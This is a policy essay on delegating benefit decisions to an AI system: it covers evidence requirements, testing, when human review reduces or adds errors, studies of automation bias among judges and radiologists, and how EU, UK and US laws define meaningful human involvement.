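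When the system has to give reasons, it should therefore have to supply evidence. If it refuses a claim because of income, it would have to link to the payslip, mark the figure it used and show the calculation. A fluent paragraph about the claimant's circumstances wouldn't be enough. If the link is missing or the figure isn't in the document, the refusal shouldn't go out. A separate program can check every refusal for the link and the figure, though it won't detect whether the system has treated a one-off payment as monthly income.

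Some choices affect every claim and belong in a general statement of reasons. Suppose the system grants a claim only when it estimates at least a 90% chance that the claimant qualifies. Whoever set that threshold decided that the agency should refuse many eligible people to avoid paying a few ineligible ones. In the later article, Caputo uses the term "value laundering" for hiding a political choice like this inside an opaque system. He would require the agency to explain publicly how it chose such settings.

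### Who may withdraw the delegation

Giving one elected person the power to remove whoever acts on their behalf makes it clear whom to blame. A recent US ruling supports giving one person this power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on 29 June the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to strike down a law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. In the passage that Texas Standard quotes, the majority reasons that subordinates stay accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if he can remove them.

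But governments also have reasons to prevent whoever is in office from controlling some decisions. Rost gives the example of central banks, which set interest rates independently because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election. Similarly, a minister facing a budget gap may be tempted to have the system refuse more claims.

Either the benefits agency's director or a body outside the agency, such as the appeals tribunal, should be able to narrow the system's authority or stop the system without the other's consent. Widening its authority should require both to agree. The outside body's power has to be binding. In 2012, twelve national parliaments formally objected to a proposed EU law on the right to strike, which obliged the European Commission to review the proposal but not to drop it. The Commission did withdraw it, but said this was because member governments didn't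 support it. A tribunal that could only object would likewise be unable to stop the agency from widening the system's authority.

The authority should also end on a fixed date unless both bodies renew it. Otherwise it continues by default, and someone has to act to stop it and perhaps pay the supplier a termination fee.

Finally, the terms should treat stopping the system separately from cancelling its past decisions. Caputo warns that if a court set aside every decision by a flawed system, it could leave large numbers of people waiting, many of whom the flaw never affected. After the payslip error, the agency should reopen only the 3,000 refusals that the error caused, so it must keep records that allow it to find them.

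### What evidence widens or narrows the delegation

A system's good record under supervision is weak evidence that it can work unsupervised. Suppose a system's drafts are wrong in 5% of disability claims and officials correct four-fifths of those errors, so that 1% of final decisions are wrong. If the agency removes the officials because the error rate is only 1%, it rises to 5%. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) bases a system's authority on its accuracy before correction, because accuracy after correction also depends on how diligent the officials were. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the evidence should come mainly from external validation rather than the system's own statements of confidence.

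Before widening the delegation, the agency could have officials decide 300 randomly chosen claims without seeing the system's drafts, then compare their decisions with the drafts. If every draft is right, the agency can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The test takes 150 hours. Showing in the same way that disastrous errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 claims would take 30,000 claims and 15,000 hours, almost all the time the officials have in a year. Testing can therefore justify relying on the system where mistakes would be ordinary, but only the limits on stakes and timing protect claimants from rare disasters.

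Once the system is deciding claims, officials who check 100 random files a week have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of an error that affects 3% of claims, provided they recognise it. By then about 60 people would have had a wrong decision. One such case should be enough to suspend the system's authority over similar claims while the agency investigates. Widening the system's authority should always take more evidence than narrowing it, because a mistaken suspension mostly takes up officials' time, while a mistaken extension harms claimants.

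Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next. In the later article, Caputo proposes requiring an agency to give notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update materially changes outcomes, the factors behind them, the treatment of different groups or the system's basic design. Averages can hide such a change. A new version might still refuse 30% of claims overall but refuse many more claims from people who are paid weekly. Caputo also wants someone outside the agency to audit its tests, since internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they examine.

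The agency can work out how many updates it has time to test. The weekly checks take 2,500 of the 3,000 hours available each year, which leaves 500, enough for three tests of 300 files. If the supplier releases a new version every month, the agency should adopt at most three a year. That requires a contract that lets it keep running an old version. If the supplier won't agree, the system should go back to drafting after each untested update until officials have checked the update.

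## Designing human review of individual decisions

Officials who review the system's decisions will correct some mistakes and introduce others. Suppose the benefits agency's system gets 2% of its 100,000 claims wrong, and officials review every decision. They correct 30% of the 2,000 errors, or 600, but wrongly overturn 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, or 980. The number of wrong decisions rises from 2,000 to 2,380, even though each of the ten officials has corrected about 60 errors that year.

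### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if ce > f(1 − e), which is the same as

c/f > (1 − e)/e

When the system gets 2% of decisions wrong, human review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. The agency's officials are only 30 times as likely. The required ratio rises as the system improves.

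| System's error rate | Ratio c/f needed | Wrong decisions before review | Wrong decisions after the same officials review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10,000 | 7,900 |
| 5% | 19 | 5,000 | 4,450 |
| 2% | 49 | 2,000 | 2,380 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 | 1,690 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 500 | 1,345 |

The officials are equally careful in every row. Their review reduces the number of wrong decisions when the system gets more than about 3.2% of claims wrong, and increases it below that rate. At 0.5%, review would increase the number even if officials caught every error, because they would also change 995 correct decisions to wrong ones.

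The agency can apply this test without knowing e, c or f. If the only possible decisions are to grant or refuse, review improves accuracy exactly when more than half of the reviewers' changes are right. Here 600 of the 1,580 changes are right, or 38%. A small panel could estimate this figure by re-examining a random sample of changed decisions. Asking the reviewers whether they are helping would be less useful. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a 2025 METR study in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer over their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster.

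Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. If officials review only refusals, they pay someone who doesn't qualify whenever they overturn a correct refusal, and someone who does whenever they overturn a wrongful one. At the same catch rates, and leaving aside staff costs, review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.6 times the harm of a wrongful grant. That seems likely when the claimant's rent depends on the payment.

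The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers catch the same share of errors however good the system is. This is too optimistic, because a better system makes fewer errors but the ones that remain are harder for people to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 801 untrained volunteers compared pairs of faces that four commercial face recognition algorithms had scored as similar. The volunteers accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches that an algorithm makes on a lenient setting, but over 20% of those it still makes on a strict one.

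The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches. Edakoth and colleagues correctly conclude that human review can significantly reduce false matches, but on these figures it would reduce total errors only if at least about 29% of the matches sent to reviewers were false. The problem is probably smaller in practice. Nine of each volunteer's twelve pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers suspicious, and the researchers picked the hardest pairs.

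### What experiments have found

People who use AI often do better than people who don't, but this doesn't show that people improve on the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

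The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same screen and equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, and about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a problem for the agency, because it would hand over decisions only once the system had become better than people at making them.

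Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results in both meta-analyses varied so much between experiments that the averages can't predict what would happen at any one agency.

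Automation bias is the usual explanation for these losses. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters judged 44 job applications. Those with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with poor AI or none, according to the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. But people also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements were true. Participants gave too little weight to the AI when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. They also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure, but this hardly affected how well they judged.

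A single session may not show how reliance on AI builds up. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared a chatbot that gave instructions, one that gave answers and one that gave both. A later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), reports that people who received direct answers came to rely on them more, then missed even obvious errors when the guidance turned wrong. The article gives no sample size or effect size, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Two other experiments had similar results. *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (MIT News) reports an MIT team's finding that AI that asked guiding questions slowed people down but left them better at spotting false news by themselves, while direct answers encouraged reliance. *Just ten minutes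 of using AI as an answer machine* (The Decoder) describes an experiment in which people lost their AI help partway through a set of fraction problems. They then solved fewer problems than people who had never had the help, and skipped almost twice as many.

Participants in such studies have little at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for being either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks. An official who has read benefit claims for ten years might review them better than a volunteer, or might have stopped reading them carefully years ago.

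### Judges and radiologists

The best evidence from a working public institution concerns bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of all cases and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

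Comparing the results is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court's assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers could see how that whole group behaved and estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a more lenient judge would not look less accurate just for being lenient.

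The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% could have done better by tossing a coin. Good and poor judges used the information in the algorithm's score in much the same way, but they used other information differently. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the others gave far more to demographic factors such as race.

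The study measures only how accurately judges predict misconduct, so it would count a judge as mistaken for releasing a mother because jail would make her lose custody of her children. The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes that standard fairer here, but the method would not work for decisions with several legitimate aims. The estimates are also too imprecise to show which judges belong to the 10%.

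The agency is better placed here, because a second reading of the file can usually establish the right answer. Suppose an official changes 158 decisions in a year and a panel finds that 60% of the changes were right. An official whose changes were right only half the time would have less than a 1% chance of doing that well by luck. The agency could let officials who pass this test keep the power to overturn decisions, and have the others refer their doubts to those who passed.

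Recommendations also influence people independently of the information they carry. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, even though the predictions themselves had not changed, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*. Albright thinks the recommendation made some decisions less risky for judges, perhaps because they could share the blame. This is encouraging for the agency's plan to have its system warn officials when a fraud suspicion looks unfounded, because it suggests that officials would respond to the warnings, though it doesn't show that they would respond to the right ones.

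More scrutiny of the judges did not help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote, while pretrial misconduct barely changed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, adds that analyses of the first randomised trial in this field found no effect.

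The radiology experiment that Autor and Manyika describe helps explain why experts gain so little from AI. In the newest version of the study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI predictions did not improve their readings on average, but the clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same X-ray. An official who reads a misleading payslip, and then sees that an AI system reached the same conclusion from it, may likewise count one piece of evidence twice.

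The experiment used old cases and counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, so it can't show what happened to patients. The AI model was also several years old. Newer models would probably make it even harder for a radiologist to add anything from the image alone, but they can't take a patient's clinical history into account unless someone provides it.

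### Green's objection to requiring review

*Man and machine* summarises an early experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people with an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but still significantly worse than the algorithm. In 2022 Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued from findings like these that requiring reviews that people can't carry out as intended is harmful as well as ineffective. The requirement reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the official who signed takes the blame instead of the people who chose and built the system.

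For example, a director at the agency who was asked about the 2,000 errors could answer that an official reviews every decision, and nobody would learn that there are now 2,380. Green would require the agency to justify using the system at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed review works, before relying on that review.

One reply is that most reviewers have badly designed jobs. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that reviewers become harder to motivate to stay vigilant as errors become rarer, and that people should decide when to trust the AI instead of checking everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job to design, using workshops and research on how work is organised. Alex Moehring, who worked on both of Agarwal's studies, suggests in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers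 could train AI to focus on what the human isn't already looking at.

Incentives matter too, despite the election result. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* reports on six experiments, with more than 1,300 participants, in which researchers traced unchecked errors to a lack of accountability for checking. Writing for SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, the team advises telling reviewers that someone will ask them what they looked at and why they approved it. Officials who have to explain their reasoning have a motive to read the file. A judge before an election instead faces a public that notices when a released defendant reoffends but never sees that a detained one would not have, and fear of a headline gives the judge a motive to do whatever is easiest to defend.

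Green seems right that the burden of proof should fall on the agency. The studies support separate parts of a better design, but none tests a complete redesigned review in a benefits agency. The agency should therefore treat its review as unproven until it has measured what share of reviewers' changes are right, and it shouldn't cite the existence of review as a reason to approve the system.

### Comparing the designs

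*Reviewing selected cases* has the strongest support. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the rest to people. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), their registered plan, called for 2,000 participants to judge eight claims under each design. The best policy significantly outperformed full automation with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the researchers recalculated for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy still sent many statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

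Selection works because it raises the error rate among the cases that reviewers see. Suppose the agency's 10,000 least certain claims contain 1,200 of the 2,000 errors. Reviewers will then correct more errors than they add if they are more than about 7 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. The agency's officials easily exceed that ratio, correcting 360 errors and adding 88.

This depends on the system being uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's to reach the same reliability. For the agency, that gap would mean reviewing 9,600 more files, which would take 4,800 more hours. An agency buying a system should therefore ask how well its confidence scores identify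 errors, as well as how often it is right. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, warns that the scores used to route cases may not be valid measures of confidence. Letting reviewers choose which cases to check looks worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was least accurate.

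*Judging before seeing the AI's draft* prevents the draft from influencing the official. It may add little accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that collecting people's own judgments first and combining them optimally with the AI's would have added almost nothing to their best policy. Judging first mainly helps the agency by revealing disagreements that an official who starts from the draft would never notice.

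*A second reader* can then settle those disagreements. Suppose officials who don't see the draft get 8% of the uncertain claims wrong, and make different mistakes from the system. They will disagree with it in 1,808 of the 10,000 cases. If the second reader settles 80% of these correctly, 1,258 wrong decisions remain across the whole year's claims.

| Design | Hours, at half an hour per reading | Wrong decisions left |
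|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 2,000 |
| Officials review every draft | 50,000 | 2,380 |
| Officials review the 10,000 least certain drafts | 5,000 | 1,728 |
| Officials decide those 10,000 without the draft, and a second official settles disagreements | 5,904 | 1,258 |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the second official, and it shrinks quickly if people and the system make the same mistakes. If the first official also made mistakes in half of the cases the system got wrong, 1,661 wrong decisions would remain, hardly fewer than with ordinary review of the same files. The radiologists' results suggest that people and systems often make the same mistakes when they work from the same document.

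*Explanations* have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis. In the second, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the analysis can't show that the explanations caused the gain. Spatola cites Stanford research that found explanations reduce over-reliance only when two conditions are met: checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided, and people have a reason to check. The payslip link that the agency requires for income refusals meets the first condition.

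Where the law requires an official to make every decision, the agency can still choose what the official sees. In the fact-checking experiment, showing the AI's full assessment worked best when people had to make every decision. A simple three-level signal, like a traffic light, did about as well. Either would give the official more information than the word "refuse" at the top of the screen.

### How long a review takes

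Every design must give officials enough time for each case. Twenty officials working 1,600 hours a year have 32,000 hours, or 19 minutes for each of 100,000 claims if they do nothing else. If the agency instead keeps its ten officials and AI help with applications raises the number of claims to 300,000, the officials would have about three minutes per claim. That is a tenth of the time a proper reading takes, though both arrangements might legally count as human review.

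The agency can calculate each official's maximum caseload from the reading time. At half an hour per file, one official can read 3,200 files a year. If the system sends each official more than that, the agency can hire more people, raise the threshold for review, or hold the extra decisions until somebody has read them. Holding decisions harms claimants who are waiting for money, so the agency should hold only refusals. The most likely outcome, however, is that officials will read faster, because that is the only option nobody has to approve.

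Military targeting shows how AI can produce more decisions than the people responsible can carefully review. The Pentagon's Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to identify possible targets and suggest how to strike them. An official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told *Wired* that output rose from fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 Iran war, according to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. That is about one target every 17 seconds around the clock. If a careful review took half an hour, 100 targets would need five people working ten hours each, and 5,000 would need 250. Savage Minds says a handful of operators can now do what once took thousands of personnel.

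The figure comes second-hand from one official, without the number of targets attacked or the number of people who examined each one. A commander might have chosen 50 of the 5,000 and studied those carefully. But even then, the software would have discarded the other 4,950 or left them for people to discard at a glance.

### Reasons for review that don't depend on accuracy

If the agency's panel finds that most of the officials' changes are wrong, even on selected cases, then letting one official overturn a routine decision leaves claimants worse off, and the agency should stop allowing it. The officials may still have reason to read files.

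Reviewers who are poor at correcting individual decisions can still detect that the system has changed. Even if officials recognise only 30% of the payslip errors they meet in the weekly check of 100 random files, they have a 60% chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 93% chance within three weeks. To detect a change, they only need to report what they find, so a false alarm leads to an investigation but doesn't affect anyone's claim. Reading files regularly also maintains the skills the agency would need if it had to take the work back.

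Claimants who ask for human review differ from claimants in general. Suppose 600 of the agency's 30,000 refusals are wrong, and 450 of those wrongly refused are among the 6,000 people who ask for review. The error rate in the reopened cases is then 7.5%, high enough for even the agency's unimpressive officials to correct more errors than they introduce. The officials should also do better than usual, because a claimant can give them information the system never had, such as that the payment was a one-off. The clinical history gave the radiologists a similar advantage. Review at a claimant's request may therefore keep improving accuracy long after general review has stopped doing so.

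Accuracy doesn't apply to some decisions. Whether hardship excuses a missed deadline depends on how much weight to give the hardship, and an official who weighs it differently from the system hasn't made an error that a panel could count. The agency can still check whether officials treat similar cases alike and whether they rely on things like race, as the less skilled judges did.

The last reason for human review is that someone should answer to the person affected. Tasioulas's argument for this holds even if the official is less accurate than the machine, but it applies only to officials who actually make the decision. Someone who signs a fraud finding without reading it can't explain it to the claimant, so the agency would gain nothing by paying someone to sign. If the official does read the file, hear the claimant and decide, the agency should publish how many extra mistakes this causes,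 so that the legislature can judge whether having a person decide is worth the harm.

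## Writing the human role into law

An official who signs a refusal without reading it satisfies any law that only requires a person to be involved. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so begun to specify what kind of involvement they require. They disagree about who must take part, at what point and with what power. Of the six laws compared here, only the EU's and the UK's rules on automated decisions applied in late November 2026, and the others start to apply in 2027.

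### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The wording does not settle whether this right applies when a computer produces a score and a person then acts on it.

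The EU's highest court, the CJEU, took up that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it outlined its method only broadly, citing trade secrets, and said that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself a decision if lenders drew strongly on it, and the German court hearing her case had found that they refused almost everyone whose score was too low. Otherwise she could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The court also read Article 22 as a ban, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

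If a benefits agency's officials change one draft in a thousand, the agency seems to draw on its system as strongly as the lenders drew on SCHUFA, so the drafts may legally be the decisions. Hamburg's data protection regulator drew a similar parallel with AI on the day of the judgment, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. The parallel is weaker when an agency runs its own system, because the agency can be asked to explain the draft as well as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court also relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The court gave no figure for how often a person must depart from a score, and such a figure would be a poor test because good drafts need few changes.

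### Britain's right of challenge

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new articles apply to decisions taken since 5 February 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

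A public body may now leave most significant decisions entirely to a machine, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, so to automate disability claims, an agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a basis in law and a substantial public interest.

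These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define the phrase, though anyone applying it must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. If Parliament approves, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or don't count. They could decide that thirty seconds per file is too little time for an official's involvement to be meaningful, or that it is enough. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* explains that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, says the person should also have knowledge, experience and independence. The regulator published fuller draft guidance in March 2026, and since May it has been required to write a code of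 practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*.

Critics saw the difficulty while the bill was in Parliament. A briefing published by the UK Parliament argued that a human in the loop was not a panacea but did work as a safety net. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records that one speaker in the House of Lords wanted the rules to cover "predominantly" automated decisions. The minister, Baroness Jones, had argued that such decisions inherently involve meaningful oversight, and the Act kept the word "solely".

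The Joint Committee on Human Rights has since concluded that the law needs much more than better reviewers. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticises AI developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If a supplier's update caused the agency's payslip error, the agency would answer for it under data protection law even though only the supplier could have prevented it. The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The ICO told it that the problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) doubt that one regulator could know enough about every sector. They say the government's reply was due on 14 November 2026. The government made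 no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The duty applies even when an official makes the final decision, so adding a token reviewer doesn't remove it. A system that performs only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people.

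Article 14 specifies how many people must check a system's output in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. For everything else, nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to do the job, as McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*. Benefits agencies were due to comply from August 2026, but an amendment passed this year moved the date to 2 December 2027.

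### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions cover businesses, not government agencies. They apply when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about jobs, housing, education, finance or healthcare. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), human review counts only if the reviewer understands and evaluates the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Consumers can generally opt out of automated decisions, but a business may avoid some of these obligations by offering a proper appeal to a person.

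California's SB 947, which covers only employers, has the most demanding test of the six. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over automated firing at Amazon. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told US labour regulators that its system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. At one Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff, roughly 300 had lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year.

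SB 947 requires more than the power to override. An employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the system's output with other information, such as work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. A similar rule for the agency would require officials to confirm each refusal with evidence other than the system's summary, and an official who opened the payslip would have a fair chance of noticing the one-off payment. SmarterArticles warns that reviewers may in practice check a machine against its own numbers. Enforcement is also weak, since penalties are capped at $500 per violation and workers cannot sue.

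Colorado's SB 26-189 sets a lower threshold, covering automated systems that "materially influence" an important decision even if a person makes it. After an adverse decision, people can ask for their data to be corrected and for meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That test is written for businesses, so it applies to a benefits agency only by analogy.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's attorney general can't yet enforce it. A federal court order bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The challengers have 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make that request. If the rules were final on 1 January, the challengers used all 28 days, and the court then took three months to decide, the attorney general could not act on violations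 committed before mid-May.

| Law | Who it covers, and when | When a person is involved | What the person must be able to do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Public bodies and businesses; in force | Before a significant decision, or on request if an exception allows automation | Not specified | Comment, human intervention, challenge |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, including those for benefits; from 2 December 2027 | While the system is in use | Understand its limits; override or stop it | None in this article |
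| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Public bodies and businesses; since 5 February 2026 | On request, after a solely automated decision | Not specified | Information, comment, human intervention, challenge |
| California's automated decision rules | Businesses only; from 1 January 2027 | If the business relies on human review or appeal to avoid other duties | Evaluate the output; change the decision | Opt-out or human appeal |
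| California SB 947 | Employers only; from 1 July 2027 | Before the employer acts on the output | Corroborate the output from other evidence | Notice afterwards; only public authorities enforce |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of covered systems; from 1 January 2027, with state enforcement barred for now | On request, after an adverse decision | Carry out a "meaningful" review | Corrected data; reconsideration if commercially reasonable |

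### One refusal under two laws

Suppose the payslip error makes the agency's system refuse a claim worth £2,000 a year, and no official sees the file.

In an EU country, the agency would first have to show that a law allows it to automate refusals. It could hardly rely on consent, because a claimant who needs the money for rent isn't free to say no. Without such a law, the refusal is illegal even if she never complains. If a law does allow automated refusals, she still has at least the right to comment, challenge the refusal and have a person intervene. She can also ask for meaningful information about the system's logic, which might reveal how it calculated her income.

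In the UK, the agency needs no special permission to automate this refusal, because the decision uses income data and no health data. The refusal stands until the claimant challenges it. If the agency's letter explains that a machine made the decision and how to ask for a person to review it, she can ask, and an official can check the payslip and correct the mistake within a week. If she is ill and doesn't open the letter, no official reviews the refusal. The EU rule requires the legislature to decide in advance whether to automate, while the UK rule relies more on the claimant to ask for a review.

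Suppose an official signs each refusal after a quick look at the system's summary. In the EU, the agency could argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. The claimant could reply, citing SCHUFA, that officials nearly always follow the drafts. In the UK, she keeps her four safeguards only if the official's involvement wasn't meaningful. Otherwise she has to rely on whatever appeal the benefits law provides. To win either argument, she would need the agency's records of how long officials spend on each file and how often they disagree with the system.

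### Token reviewers, missing time and missing knowledge

It can be cheap to put a person in the process just to escape the rules on automated decisions. In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this practice "quasi-automation". If an official spends thirty seconds on each of the agency's 30,000 refusals a year, the work takes 250 hours and costs £7,500. If the agency admits that the decisions are automated and 6,000 people ask for an official to spend an hour on their case, it costs £180,000. UK law doesn't permit the thirty-second check, since a glance isn't meaningful involvement, but someone has to discover that it's happening.

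The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) says that many organisations already describe their systems as "decision support" instead of automated decision-making. It also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. But A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO examined more than 30 employers' use of recruitment tools and found that the employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective oversight. The two findings cover different groups, but they suggest that surveys overstate how much checking happens.

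Under a lower threshold such as Colorado's "materially influence", adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from the law. That threshold also covers many more decisions, including careful ones in which the system played a modest part. Spatola cites work by Ruschemeier and Hondrich that supports a lower threshold. They argue that the line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can shape a decision that is officially human.

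None of the six laws sets a minimum time for review or a maximum caseload for reviewers. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for the UK public sector, calls for "timely, meaningful, and competent" review, but that gives an agency no number to budget for. Green's objection to mandatory review is based on a study of 41 policies, as Crick notes, so unrealistic demands on reviewers are common. British ministers could use their power to define meaningful involvement to address part of the problem, for example by excluding reviews by officials whose caseloads leave less than half an hour per file.

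A right to challenge a machine's decision is also of little use to someone who doesn't know a machine made it. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the Joint Committee heard evidence that people often don't know that AI was involved or that they can challenge its use. If an unclear letter cut requests by two-thirds across the board, only 150 of the agency's 600 wrongly refused claimants would ask for a person to decide, instead of 450.

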